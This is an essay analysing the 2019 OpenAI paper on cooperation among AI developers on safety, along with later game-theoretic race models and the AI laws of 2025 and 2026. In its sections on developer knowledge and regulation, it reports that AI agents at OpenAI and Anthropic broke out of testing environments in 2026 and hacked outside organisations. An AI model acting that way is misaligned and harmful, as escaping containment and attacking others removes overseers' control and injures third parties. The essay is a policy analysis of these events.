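# The 2019 OpenAI argument for cooperation among AI developers on safety

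## The 2019 paper and the question it asked

In 2019 researchers at OpenAI, the American company that later made ChatGPT, argued that competition could push AI companies to spend less on safety than they would like. A single company cannot easily fix this alone, because if it takes more care than its rivals it may fall behind them. But all of the companies could do better if each had good reason to expect the others to take care too. OpenAI was itself one of the competitors, and some of the people involved later went to another, Anthropic, whose leaders have described the effect of rivalry on safety rather differently.

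OpenAI published the argument on 10 July 2019 in two forms. The full version is a research paper, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield. The short version is a blog post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director.

### Responsible development, cooperation and defection

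According to Askell and colleagues, a careful company tests the safety and security of a system while building it and studies the system's likely effects on society before release. It is also willing to delay a release, or to abandon a research project that cannot meet a high standard of safety. Companies can do more or less of this, but Askell and colleagues simplify the argument by setting a threshold. A company has developed a system responsibly if most people would tolerate the risk of harm, given how severe the harm would be, and if the evidence for that risk estimate is also acceptable.

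Under the condition about evidence, a developer that doesn't test a system properly has failed to develop it responsibly, even if the system turns out to be harmless. The authors add that the risk of catastrophic, irreversible harm will generally have to be very low.

The paper uses "safety" broadly, to cover accidents, deliberate misuse and "structural risks", a term it takes from Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. Structural risks are the ways a technology can do damage by changing the conditions people live and act under. Examples include job losses and a greater danger of war.

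A collective action problem is a situation in which everyone would be better off if everyone cooperated, yet each party believes it is better off not cooperating. Pollution is a familiar example, which the paper mentions. Suppose ten factories discharge waste into a river and also draw their water from it. Every owner would gladly pay for a filter if that made the river clean. But one filter barely changes the water, and the owner who installs it has higher costs than the other nine. So nobody installs one, and the river stays polluted, which none of the owners wanted. In AI development, months of testing correspond to the filter, and lost time corresponds to the higher costs.

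OpenAI's blog post makes the same point with cars. People would not pay much for a car without working brakes, so a carmaker normally has good commercial reasons to fit them. But if several companies are trying to develop a similar product, each can feel pressure to rush it out with less safety work. The post then describes a hypothetical AI company with a very accurate image recognition model. Its engineers have not yet properly checked how the model performs in the real world, and the company knows it lacks the tests to find out everything the model can do. It fears that a competitor will get to market first, so it releases the model anyway, taking the risk that its limited in-house testing was not enough. In another scenario, several companies sell drone software with a feature that supposedly explains the software's decisions. The companies know the explanations are misleading, but the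 product satisfies the regulator's criteria, and nobody outside the companies notices until there is a catastrophe.

The paper's definition of a collective action problem is slightly looser than the one it adapts. Jon Elster, a social theorist drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, required that each party do better by not cooperating, whatever the others do. Askell and colleagues require only that it do better given what it expects the others to do. Their definition therefore includes cases in which expectations are the only obstacle to cooperation. If a company skimps on testing only because it thinks its rivals will, good evidence that they won't removes its reason to skimp. Under Elster's condition, such evidence would not help, and someone would have to change what the companies stand to gain or lose.

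The public should not want every collective action problem solved. In a price war, each firm cuts its prices because the others are cutting theirs, and the firms lose while their customers mostly gain. Antitrust law exists partly to stop firms from cooperating to end price wars. "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" addresses a different case, in which competition makes AI systems less safe than both society and the companies would want. Whether AI companies have that preference is an empirical question, and the authors say only that they believe many do.

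A company cooperates if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and defects if it doesn't. "Defect" is a term from game theory and need not imply bad faith. The authors point out that a company may defect unintentionally because it doesn't foresee the consequences of spending very little on safety.

Companies that cooperate in this sense all keep up their safety work, but they still compete for customers and researchers and to build the best models. The paper borrows the business term "coopetition" for this mix. Such cooperation is easy to mistake for an end to competition, partly because OpenAI had also promised in 2018 to stop competing with a rival and assist it under certain conditions, which is a much stronger commitment. Testing and delayed releases take time, so an industry that cooperated would probably move somewhat more slowly than one that did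 not, even if nobody had agreed to slow down.

### Why AI and not other industries?

Askell, a philosopher who had written a doctoral thesis on infinite ethics before joining OpenAI, presented the argument in a lunchtime talk on 29 April 2019, about ten weeks before the paper came out. The talk was at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. The abstract, in the Berkman Klein Center's *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), opens with an objection. If competitive pressure makes AI developers cut corners on safety, why don't companies in other private markets do so more often?

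The objection is good because nothing in the river example is specific to AI. Drug companies gain a great deal from reaching the market early, yet they don't normally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulators, courts and customers make established industries bear more of the cost of their safety failures. The firms still compete, but they maintain a minimum level of safety that most people find acceptable. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI, and buyers had few ways to tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

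The argument is therefore less hostile to competition than a quick summary suggests. It holds that the danger comes from strong competition combined with weak outside pressure, and it would be much weaker if that pressure became strong. The authors also admit in a footnote that their explanation might be wrong. An unidentified factor may be keeping other industries from racing to the bottom, and it could do the same for AI.

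### The setting and the people

Others besides OpenAI worried about a race. The paper takes the idea that AI developers might race to the bottom from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, and its authors thank Shulman, among others, for comments. On 20 June 2019, three weeks before the paper came out, the Foresight Institute, a non-profit concerned with new technologies, held a meeting in San Francisco on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. People from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain took part. *Artificial General Intelligence*, the report of the meeting by Duettmann, Karp and colleagues, quotes DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis on the need to avoid a harmful race to the finish in which developers cut corners and safety suffers. So people at two or more of the leading developers were describing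 the danger in much the same terms. The 2019 paper added an analysis of what sort of problem such a race would be and of the conditions under which companies could get out of it.

Earlier that year, Askell, Brundage and Clark had discussed AI policy in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. They recorded it on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that it at first declined to release in full. Askell thought the field had become a little more hopeful because people were moving from describing problems to looking for mechanisms that might solve them, and gave greater cooperation as an example. Brundage argued that people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about its distant ones had more in common than they thought, including a concern with avoiding collective action problems.

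Clark's remarks about races concerned militaries. Clark said that if AI researchers refused to talk to militaries at all, militaries might not listen to their ideas about safety when the United States and China built autonomous drone swarms, and an arms race over them could develop quickly. The worry in the paper is about companies. The only point about states in the blog post Clark signed is that finding ways for them to cooperate on AI safety would become more important in the coming years.

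Two weeks before the paper appeared, Clark also gave evidence to the science committee of the US House of Representatives. Clark (2019), in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, listed commercial pressure among the reasons to expect further progress, since AI was now good enough to give many organisations an economic reason to invest in it. Clark proposed mostly public remedies, such as government testing of AI systems on the market and more money for academic research. In a footnote, Clark explained that he could be blunt because OpenAI did not deploy commercial products and so had no business that regulation might damage. The paper therefore describes the temptation to rush a product out from the position of a company that did not yet sell one.

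Two of the four people who signed the paper or the post later went to Anthropic. Clark co-founded it, according to a biography from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and Askell joined as a researcher. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until 2024, and Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, remained in academia.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was also at OpenAI in 2019, but there is no good basis for reading the paper as an early statement of his views. He is not an author, and the acknowledgments, which thank Clark and some twenty others, do not mention him. The paper cites his earlier technical work on AI safety, as many papers of the period did. If Anthropic's later position departs from the 2019 argument, that may be because different people hold the two views rather than because anyone changed their mind.

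One early online comment on the paper discussed remedies rather than the diagnosis. The commenter asked why prizes for cooperation between organisations were so rare, and guessed that whoever funds them gains too little from doing so, which itself looks like a small collective action problem. De Neufville (2021) summarised a primer by de Neufville and Seth Baum that surveyed writing on the wider subject, including the kinds of collective action that AI may call for, the kinds of race that might occur and the solutions that people had proposed.

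### How much the paper claims

Askell and colleagues define their scope more carefully than many later references to "the race" in AI do. They write about private companies. They leave for further research how competition would differ if governments led or supported the work, and what role legal institutions would play when the companies are in different countries.

The authors also say that they are analysing pessimistic scenarios, not making predictions. The scenarios all assume that a company gains at least a moderate advantage from being first to develop or release a kind of system. They concede that this may be false for AI. A company that arrives later can use the leader's research, and it knows more about the market and what regulators will demand. If these benefits are large, companies have less reason to sacrifice safety for speed. The analysis also assumes that several companies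 are competing to stay ahead and that none has an entrenched lead.

The argument is therefore conditional, which affects how one can test it. To support it, evidence has to show companies taking less care because of what they expect competitors to do. One company's unsafe release does not confirm the argument, since the company may have been careless for reasons unrelated to its rivals. A period in which developers behaved well would not refute it if there had been little to gain from being first.

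The model also simplifies the companies themselves. It gives each of them two options, though real companies choose among many levels of care, and it assumes that each understands perfectly what the other is doing. In practice it may be hard to tell whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and the authors say that a fuller analysis would need to treat this more realistically.

For much of the paper, they also assume that companies care only about profit. They do not believe this, and they warn that treating companies this way can help make it true. They adopt the assumption as a kind of worst case, because they think a company's other motives, such as wanting to benefit people, will usually push towards more care and rarely against it. That seems a little quick, since a company convinced that it is more responsible than its rivals has a reason other than profit to get ahead of them,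 and it may accept some extra risk to do so. But the assumption is a useful starting point, because it lets one ask how much care a company would take if only its customers, the courts and regulators gave it a reason to.

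## Why market pressure, liability and regulation may not make AI safe enough

Before they bring in rivalry, Askell and colleagues ask whether a company would have enough reason to make its AI systems safe if it had no competitors to worry about. They think it may not. Their reasoning has four steps:

1. Responsible development costs time and money, and it can make a system less capable or less profitable.
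2. In most industries customers, courts and regulators make much of that spending worthwhile, because they reward safe products and penalise dangerous ones.
3. For AI, all three of these pressures are weaker.
4. So a company that follows its financial interests will spend less on safety than would be best for society, even before it thinks about its competitors.

### What care costs and what usually pays for it

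Developing AI safely takes staff, data and months of testing. It can also mean lost sales. A speed limit makes a self-driving car safer but less useful, and a company that refuses to build a facial recognition system because it might undermine civil liberties gives up the revenue. A company that delays a release can also lose the advantages of being first.

The argument holds even if some safety work is profitable. Testing finds faults that customers would have complained about, so a company will do that much anyway. The problem arises when another month of testing would add less to profits than a month spent on the next model.

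The second step comes from the economics of product safety. Buyers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it or refuse it. Accidents damage the maker's reputation, lead to lawsuits and may prompt stricter rules. A company that expects to be in business for a long time therefore has good reason to take care. But this incentive depends on the company knowing how safe its product is and on customers being able to find out, either before they buy or from other people's accidents. Product liability law and safety regulation exist partly to help when companies or customers lack this information.

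This argument assumes that companies care only about profit, a simplification that the paper does not accept as true. By 2019, employees at technology firms had already shown that they cared about the social effects of their work. But financial incentives matter even for a well-meaning company because, as OpenAI's blog post put it, systems are more likely to be safe if a company's economic interests don't conflict with its wish to be responsible.

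The paper doesn't explain how the assumption could help make itself true. One way is that a company that believes its rivals care only about profit will expect them to skimp on safety, which gives it a reason to skimp too.

### What buyers can find out

Buyers of an AI system cannot easily judge its safety, much as airline passengers cannot judge the safety of aviation software. Even experts struggle to explain why a neural network, the kind of program behind modern AI, makes a particular decision. Buyers who cannot tell a safe system from a risky one won't pay more for the safe one. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor way to tell them apart when the first accident might be catastrophic.

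Buyers can get more safety information than they could in 2019. California's SB 53, which the law firm Goodwin (2025) describes as the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a report by the time they release a new model, summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and the part outside evaluators played in it (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or security.

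This law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. For example, a model might give expert help with a biological weapon. A bank that wants a model for customer service would bear very little of that harm, so it has little financial reason to pay more for a safer model, even if it reads the report carefully. There is little public evidence about whether customers pay more for safer models, but better information should mainly help with risks to the buyers themselves, which these reports don't cover.

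### What developers and regulators can measure

Developers may not know how safe their systems are. Nobody can test every possible input to a large model, and its failures are hard to predict. An overconfident company may skip precautions it would have wanted if it had understood the risk. A regulator that also lacks this knowledge may be too strict or too lax.

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 illustrate the difficulty. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. Developers test systems partly to learn what they can do, so both companies had evidently misjudged either their models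 or the barriers around them.

Anthropic has also met this problem in its own safety policy. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if a company gives itself a fixed list of requirements for future models, it is likely to spend nearly all its effort on items that turn out to matter little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list.

Governments face what Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench bad policies, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies, which hold much of the expertise, design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check those disclosures.

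The European Union has gone further by giving its AI Office, part of the European Commission, the power to demand access to a model and evaluate it. The Office sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews. So regulators know more than they did in 2019, although they still depend heavily on the companies for information.

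### Harm to outsiders, and the limits of liability

Economists call a harm that falls on someone outside a transaction a negative externality. In 2018 Volkswagen recalled more than 8,000 vehicles because of a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people who bought the cars. With AI, people outside the transaction can suffer more than the buyer, as defendants would if software that assesses the risk of releasing them before trial were biased.

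A company may want to prevent harm from its AI but find that the safeguards cost more than they earn. Microsoft argued in 2018 that people could misuse facial recognition to violate privacy or suppress political speech, and it called for regulation to require companies to invest in safeguards.

Courts can correct some externalities by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but future generations cannot sue. Courts also need to identify who caused the harm, which is difficult when it is spread thinly, as when many AI systems together reduce people's trust in what they read online.

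A company also cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. If a $100 million precaution would remove the risk, it would prevent expected damage worth ten times its cost, yet leave the company $90 million worse off on average. Insurance can raise the amount available to pay for damage, but Askell and colleagues point out that some harms may be too large for an insurer as well.

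The Hugging Face breach harmed an organisation outside OpenAI, and Bot Mutiny mentions a lawsuit connected with it. Cases like this could give developers a stronger reason to secure their tests, if they expect to lose and pay damages. Liability would still be limited for much larger harms, because a court can't collect a trillion dollars from a company that doesn't have it.

The new state laws add little to private liability. Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the bill's sponsors gave up liability provisions before it passed and that lobbying by the technology industry weakened it. New York's RAISE Act expressly creates no right for injured people to sue under it, according to the law firm Davis Polk. But SB 53 leaves other legal duties in place, so victims in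 California can still rely on ordinary law.

### Rules for the most advanced models

Askell and colleagues gave several reasons in 2019 why good AI regulation would be hard to write. Regulators would need to understand the technology in detail. Clumsy rules can discourage innovation and even increase risk. Companies can move to another country, so governments may relax their rules to compete for them. A regulator that reacts after the event may also be too slow for systems that act faster than people can. They cite flash crashes, in which trading algorithms send prices plunging before anyone can intervene.

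Legislators have since written rules anyway. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's bulletin, describes the European ones, which apply to general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Main duties on the largest developers | Evaluate models, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents, protect against cyberattack | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on risks at release, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar to California, with incident reports within 72 hours |
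| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines are small. SB 53's maximum is $1 million per violation, cut from $10 million by amendments, according to a California Assembly analysis. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so the maximum is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. An earlier bill tied penalties to the cost of computing, with up to 10% for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that used $1 billion of computing, the fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million. Europe's maximum is in a similar range, at 3% of turnover, or $300 million for a company with a turnover of $10 billion. A company deciding whether to delay a profitable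 release would probably take a fine of that size into account if it thought the fine was likely.

Another weakness of SB 53 as an incentive is that it penalises a developer for breaking its own published framework but sets no minimum level of safety for that framework. A developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change, with a justification, within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a company to promise less. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on disclosure as the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Even if that is right, disclosure creates a strong incentive only if its readers can reward or punish the company.

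The summer's hacks were an early test of these laws. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not cover OpenAI's. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, has called this a mistake. The law probably did not apply because it requires a developer to report a loss of control over a model only if the loss causes death or bodily injury, and it counts harm from a catastrophic risk only if the risk meets the high threshold described above.

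The state still had other means. The California Attorney General's office announced that it had demanded information from OpenAI as part of a formal investigation (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). By then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026), OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. A company might make that request because it wants higher standards only if they also bind its rivals, or because it wants to look responsible while the state investigates it, so the request is weak evidence of what OpenAI really prefers.

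The EU's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The European Commission says it prefers dialogue with companies and holds its formal powers in reserve. By early December it was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which Stanciuc reports could open that month or in January. But the Act exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. Developers in Europe therefore could face a serious penalty, but they cannot yet tell how likely it is.

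### Progress that outruns correction

Customers and courts mostly respond after something has gone wrong. Askell and colleagues worry that AI might improve too suddenly for a late response to work. They imagine a company that develops tools for cyberattack and defence more than a decade ahead of everyone else. It could seize resources or undermine its competitors without waiting for customers to approve, and a court might be unable to enforce a judgment against it. If progress is this sudden, they argue, checks before release may do more good than penalties afterwards. They add that fast but continuous progress could have the same effect.

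Events so far fit the milder version. Developers have got ahead of the law without a ten-year lead. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed SB 53 in September 2025. Within a year of that signing, models had done something serious that SB 53 did not cover. The law could partly catch up, because SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027.

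Amodei thinks lawmakers' recent steps are at least a year behind the technology. He says the risks were too unclear in 2023 and 2024 for anyone to write good binding rules, so Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models, and the government to be able to block a release that poses unacceptable risks. Established companies may find such rules easier to bear than newcomers would, which is a reason for some caution about the proposal's details. But the call for testing before release follows from the same worry that Askell and colleagues had.

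### Why drug makers do not cut the same corners

Askell and colleagues explain the drug industry's record by arguing that outside pressure keeps up a minimum level of safety. According to Amodei, a medicine typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European regulatory process. Drug companies still compete, but a company that skips the trials doesn't get ahead of its rivals, because it can't sell the drug.

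SB 53 does not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model, and the developer may publish its report on the day of release. The AI Office can ask a developer to withdraw a model in serious cases, but this normally happens after the model is on sale. Strong rules need not hurt an industry. According to OpenAI's post, airlines as a whole benefit commercially from governments' close attention to safety and from the detailed investigation of every incident.

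The explanation is plausible, but "The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" does not test it. The paper mentions similar worries about haste in using nanotechnology in food, which fits the idea that new industries are more vulnerable. It also acknowledges that building a strong lead may be a poor strategy in some technological races, in which case companies would have less reason to hurry.

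A drug trial tests what one product does to patients with a particular condition. People can use a general-purpose AI model in ways that its developer never thought of, so a regulator with the power to refuse approval would still have to decide what to test for.

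## How competition can lower safety: models of a race to the bottom

Competition can further weaken a company's financial reasons to make its AI systems safe. Askell and colleagues imagine several companies developing similar systems, where each would rather finish first than second, and second than third. Each company then has more reason to work quickly than it would without rivals, and safety work takes time.

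Suppose that in OpenAI's example of the rushed image recognition model, the company and a competitor had both planned six months of testing, and the company was on course to finish a month ahead. The competitor then cuts two months of tests, which puts it a month in front. The company's model is no worse than before, but six months of testing would now put it second, so it cuts two months too. This restores the original order with both models less well tested, and the competitor has the same reason to cut as before.

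A race to the bottom on safety can start just because one company expects a rival to cut corners. Askell and colleagues think it can continue until winning is worth almost nothing to the winner, even counting the advantages of being first. They add in a footnote that a company might release a system it considers worse than no system if it thinks its rival's would be worse still.

The argument requires that safety work slow a company down compared with other things it could spend money on. Askell and colleagues allow that such work may still contribute to speed. Competition should therefore lead companies to cut mostly work whose benefits come late or go to outsiders, such as studying how people might misuse a system.

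### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) first set out the model from which the 2019 paper takes this idea. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

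The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if it wins and its system works, and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins and the rival's system works, the team receives 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

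Suppose there are two teams, both know everything about each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. The follower would then win with a system that works with probability of about s − Δ, so that is its expected payoff. If it stays behind, it expects (1 − e) × s. Overtaking stops being worthwhile when the two are equal:

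s − Δ = (1 − e) × s, which gives s = Δ/e.

The leader can't be safer than this without losing the race, and it has no reason to be less safe because it is already winning. If its lead is larger than the enmity, it can choose complete safety.

With enmity of 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader's safety is 0.5. The follower could win by cutting its safety to just under 0.1, but it would gain nothing, because it can expect 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by staying behind. If the leader tried a safety level of 0.6, the follower could win with just under 0.2, which is better than the 0.12 it would get by losing. Halving the lead to 0.2 lowers the leader's safety to 0.25 and raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 75%.

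This is a collective action problem in the 2019 paper's sense. If both teams were completely safe, the leader would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for the leader and 0.2 for the follower. In equilibrium they are 0.5 and 0.1, so even the follower, which loses either way, would do better with full safety on both sides. But assurance that the leader will be careful doesn't solve the problem, because the follower could beat a completely safe leader with safety just under 0.6, raising its payoff from 0.2 to about 0.6. Trust alone can solve the problem only if the payoffs follow a different pattern.

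Armstrong and colleagues also consider races in which each team knows only its own capability, and races in which teams don't know even their own. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 0.8 and capabilities lie between 0 and 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
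| Every team's capability | 59% | 79% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in this model, with one exception. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so it loses less by making its own victory riskier. When all capabilities are public, the top two teams are more likely to be close in capability if the field is larger. The exception occurs when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take large risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. In that case, with enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

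More surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that discovers it is weak, or that the race is close, learns that taking risks could help it win. The paper's abstract slightly overstates this by saying that danger grows with everything the teams learn. In the table, public knowledge is slightly safer than private knowledge, and the paper notes that this can happen.

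This conflicts with the 2019 paper's recommendation of more openness. The conflict is smaller than it seems, because teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model learn about capabilities, while Askell and colleagues mainly want companies to show how much care they are taking. But in practice, a company would find it hard to open its testing to outsiders without also revealing how capable its systems are.

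### How much it matters to be first

In the two-team model, the winner takes everything, and coming second is worth something only if the teams don't dislike each other too much. Latecomers usually do better in real markets. A company that arrives first can patent its inventions or keep them secret, make it hard for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and researchers. But coming later also has advantages, and Askell and colleagues cite management research that found these are often larger.

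*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models companies deciding when to deploy a system that may be unsafe. If the gain from being first is large, they deploy too early, and this is more likely when their technologies are more similar. But companies may also wait to learn from a rival's deployment, and then too few enter the market. This reduces the companies' joint profits, though someone worried mainly about safety might not mind it much.

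Askell and colleagues consider a definite endpoint speculative, and they also apply their argument to perpetual races, in which companies hurry to stay ahead rather than to reach a particular goal. The pressure to cut safety then depends on the gap between competitors. A leader far in front has little reason to trade safety for speed, as the formula Δ/e also implies. One study they cite found that perpetual races tend to end with a single entrenched leader. A monopoly might therefore take more care than a competitive market, although it would also face less pressure from customers.

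In *To regulate or not*, released in the same month as the OpenAI paper, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied how much the distance to the finish matters. In their model, virtual developers race in pairs and tend to copy the strategies that earn most. Careful developers spend on safety in each round and move at speed 1. Careless ones skip this spending and move faster, but risk a setback that wipes out their gains. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and others begin carefully and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round.

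Let v be the speed of careless work relative to careful work, and p the probability of a setback. When the final prize is close and much larger than the income from each round, developers as a group do better by being careful if p is above 1 − 1/v, but carefulness spreads through the population only if p is above 1 − 1/(3v). If careless work is 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%, and between them carefulness does not spread even though the group would do better with it.

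Han and colleagues call the region between the two the dilemma zone. At a setback risk of 50%, two careless developers finish sooner but keep their gains only half the time, so their average return per round is 1.5 × 0.5, or 75% of what two careful developers would earn. But a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize instead of half, so its average return is 1.5 × 2 × 0.5, or 1.5 times what it would earn if both were careful. Carelessness therefore spreads, even though all developers end up earning less than if they had all been careful.

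Regulation helps in the dilemma zone, between 33% and 78%. Above that range it changes nothing because developers are already careful, and below it regulation makes them worse off by slowing them down. When the prize is very distant, income from each round matters more and careful strategies do much better. Han and colleagues conclude that governments should encourage risk-taking in some such cases.

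That conclusion is less favorable to safety rules than anything in the 2019 paper. It depends on a narrow measure of welfare, the developers' average return. Han and colleagues checked that their results hold when a setback also hurts other developers in the race, but their calculation leaves out the public. If a disaster would mostly harm outsiders, rules would be worthwhile over a wider range of risks than 33% to 78%.

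### Laggards and secrets

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that whether a larger lead reduces the danger depends on the follower, so the size of the lead alone is not enough to tell which races to worry about. They model two rival states that learn more about a dangerous technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait.

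If enmity is moderate, or the follower is far behind, the follower waits, and the danger rises if it catches up. If enmity is high and the follower is fairly capable, it gambles on a version it doesn't understand. In that case, catching up makes it more careful because it can get the same performance more safely, so a close race can be safer. This result differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues largely because states in this model can wait and learn, while teams in the older model choose once.

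Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the total risk, because a modest improvement may persuade a state to use a powerful version of the technology that it would otherwise have left alone. This matters for the 2019 paper, which proposes joint safety research. The effect disappears once the technology is safe enough, or once rivals are so hostile that they would use the most powerful version anyway. It seems least worrying for AI companies that are already releasing their best systems.

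Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, return to the question of information. They keep most of the older model but add luck, so the team with the highest score is more likely to win but not certain to. A race is usually more dangerous when it is more decisive, meaning that a small lead more surely brings victory. In the limit where the highest score always wins, their formula for the leader's safety reduces to the lead divided by enmity, as in the older model.

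In their model, public knowledge of capabilities leads rivals who are far apart to compete less and rivals who are close to cut safety sharply. The first effect is stronger unless the race is highly decisive. Because AI research usually involves plenty of luck, this result considerably weakens the older warning about openness.

Two models from 2026 go further by making secrecy a cause of racing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms continuously choose their speed while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. Fudenberg and Koh ask when the firms will keep to a safe speed without a government requiring it, which they call pacing.

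Whether firms race or pace depends on how dangerous it is to run ahead. When the danger is low, racing is the only equilibrium of the simple kind studied. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. At intermediate levels, both are equilibria, and the firms may end up in either. Faster progress in safety also favours pacing. But if firms can hide new systems until they deploy them, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival can respond.

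Fudenberg and Koh's companion paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), models a race in which a firm that stops developing can't start again. If each firm learns immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop. If the news travels slowly enough, they may race forever, which makes disaster certain. They may also race forever if each suspects that the other would never stop, whatever the danger. The paper begins with remarks from January 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such an agreement. Such remarks don't commit the companies to anything, but they are at least what one would expect to hear if the companies did prefer more safety than competition allows.

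These results support the 2019 paper on openness, and they don't really contradict Armstrong and colleagues. In the older model, each team commits to a safety level once, so it can use information only to decide how much risk to take. When firms can watch each other and respond, they can also use information to check whether a rival is still cooperating. AI companies release models repeatedly, so this second picture is more realistic for most purposes. The older model may still fit a final sprint towards a system that would give its owner an overwhelming advantage.

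### Whether more safety spending would be enough

The 2019 paper proposes that companies maintain their investment in safety while they compete in other ways. In some recent models, much of the danger remains even if they do this, because speed is itself a source of risk.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, safety research and making AI more capable. A company that speeds up gets all the extra chance of winning the commercial prize but bears only part of the extra danger. Based on a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Gan assumes that at racing speed AI would go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing the best human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. In the model, if the companies followed a common rule designed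 for their joint benefit, the same progress would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

Doing more safety work without slowing down achieves far less. If every company raised the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would still be about 54%. Restraint by a single company also achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly. Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to safety controls and audits. The accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

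These results are not a forecast, because the 75% is an input and Gan chose the strength of the competition so that companies would race at the assumed speed. The comparison still suggests that if danger comes mostly from building systems faster than anyone learns to control them, companies that cooperated in the 2019 sense could be in a race that none of them would have chosen. To avoid that, they would have to agree on something closer to how fast to build.

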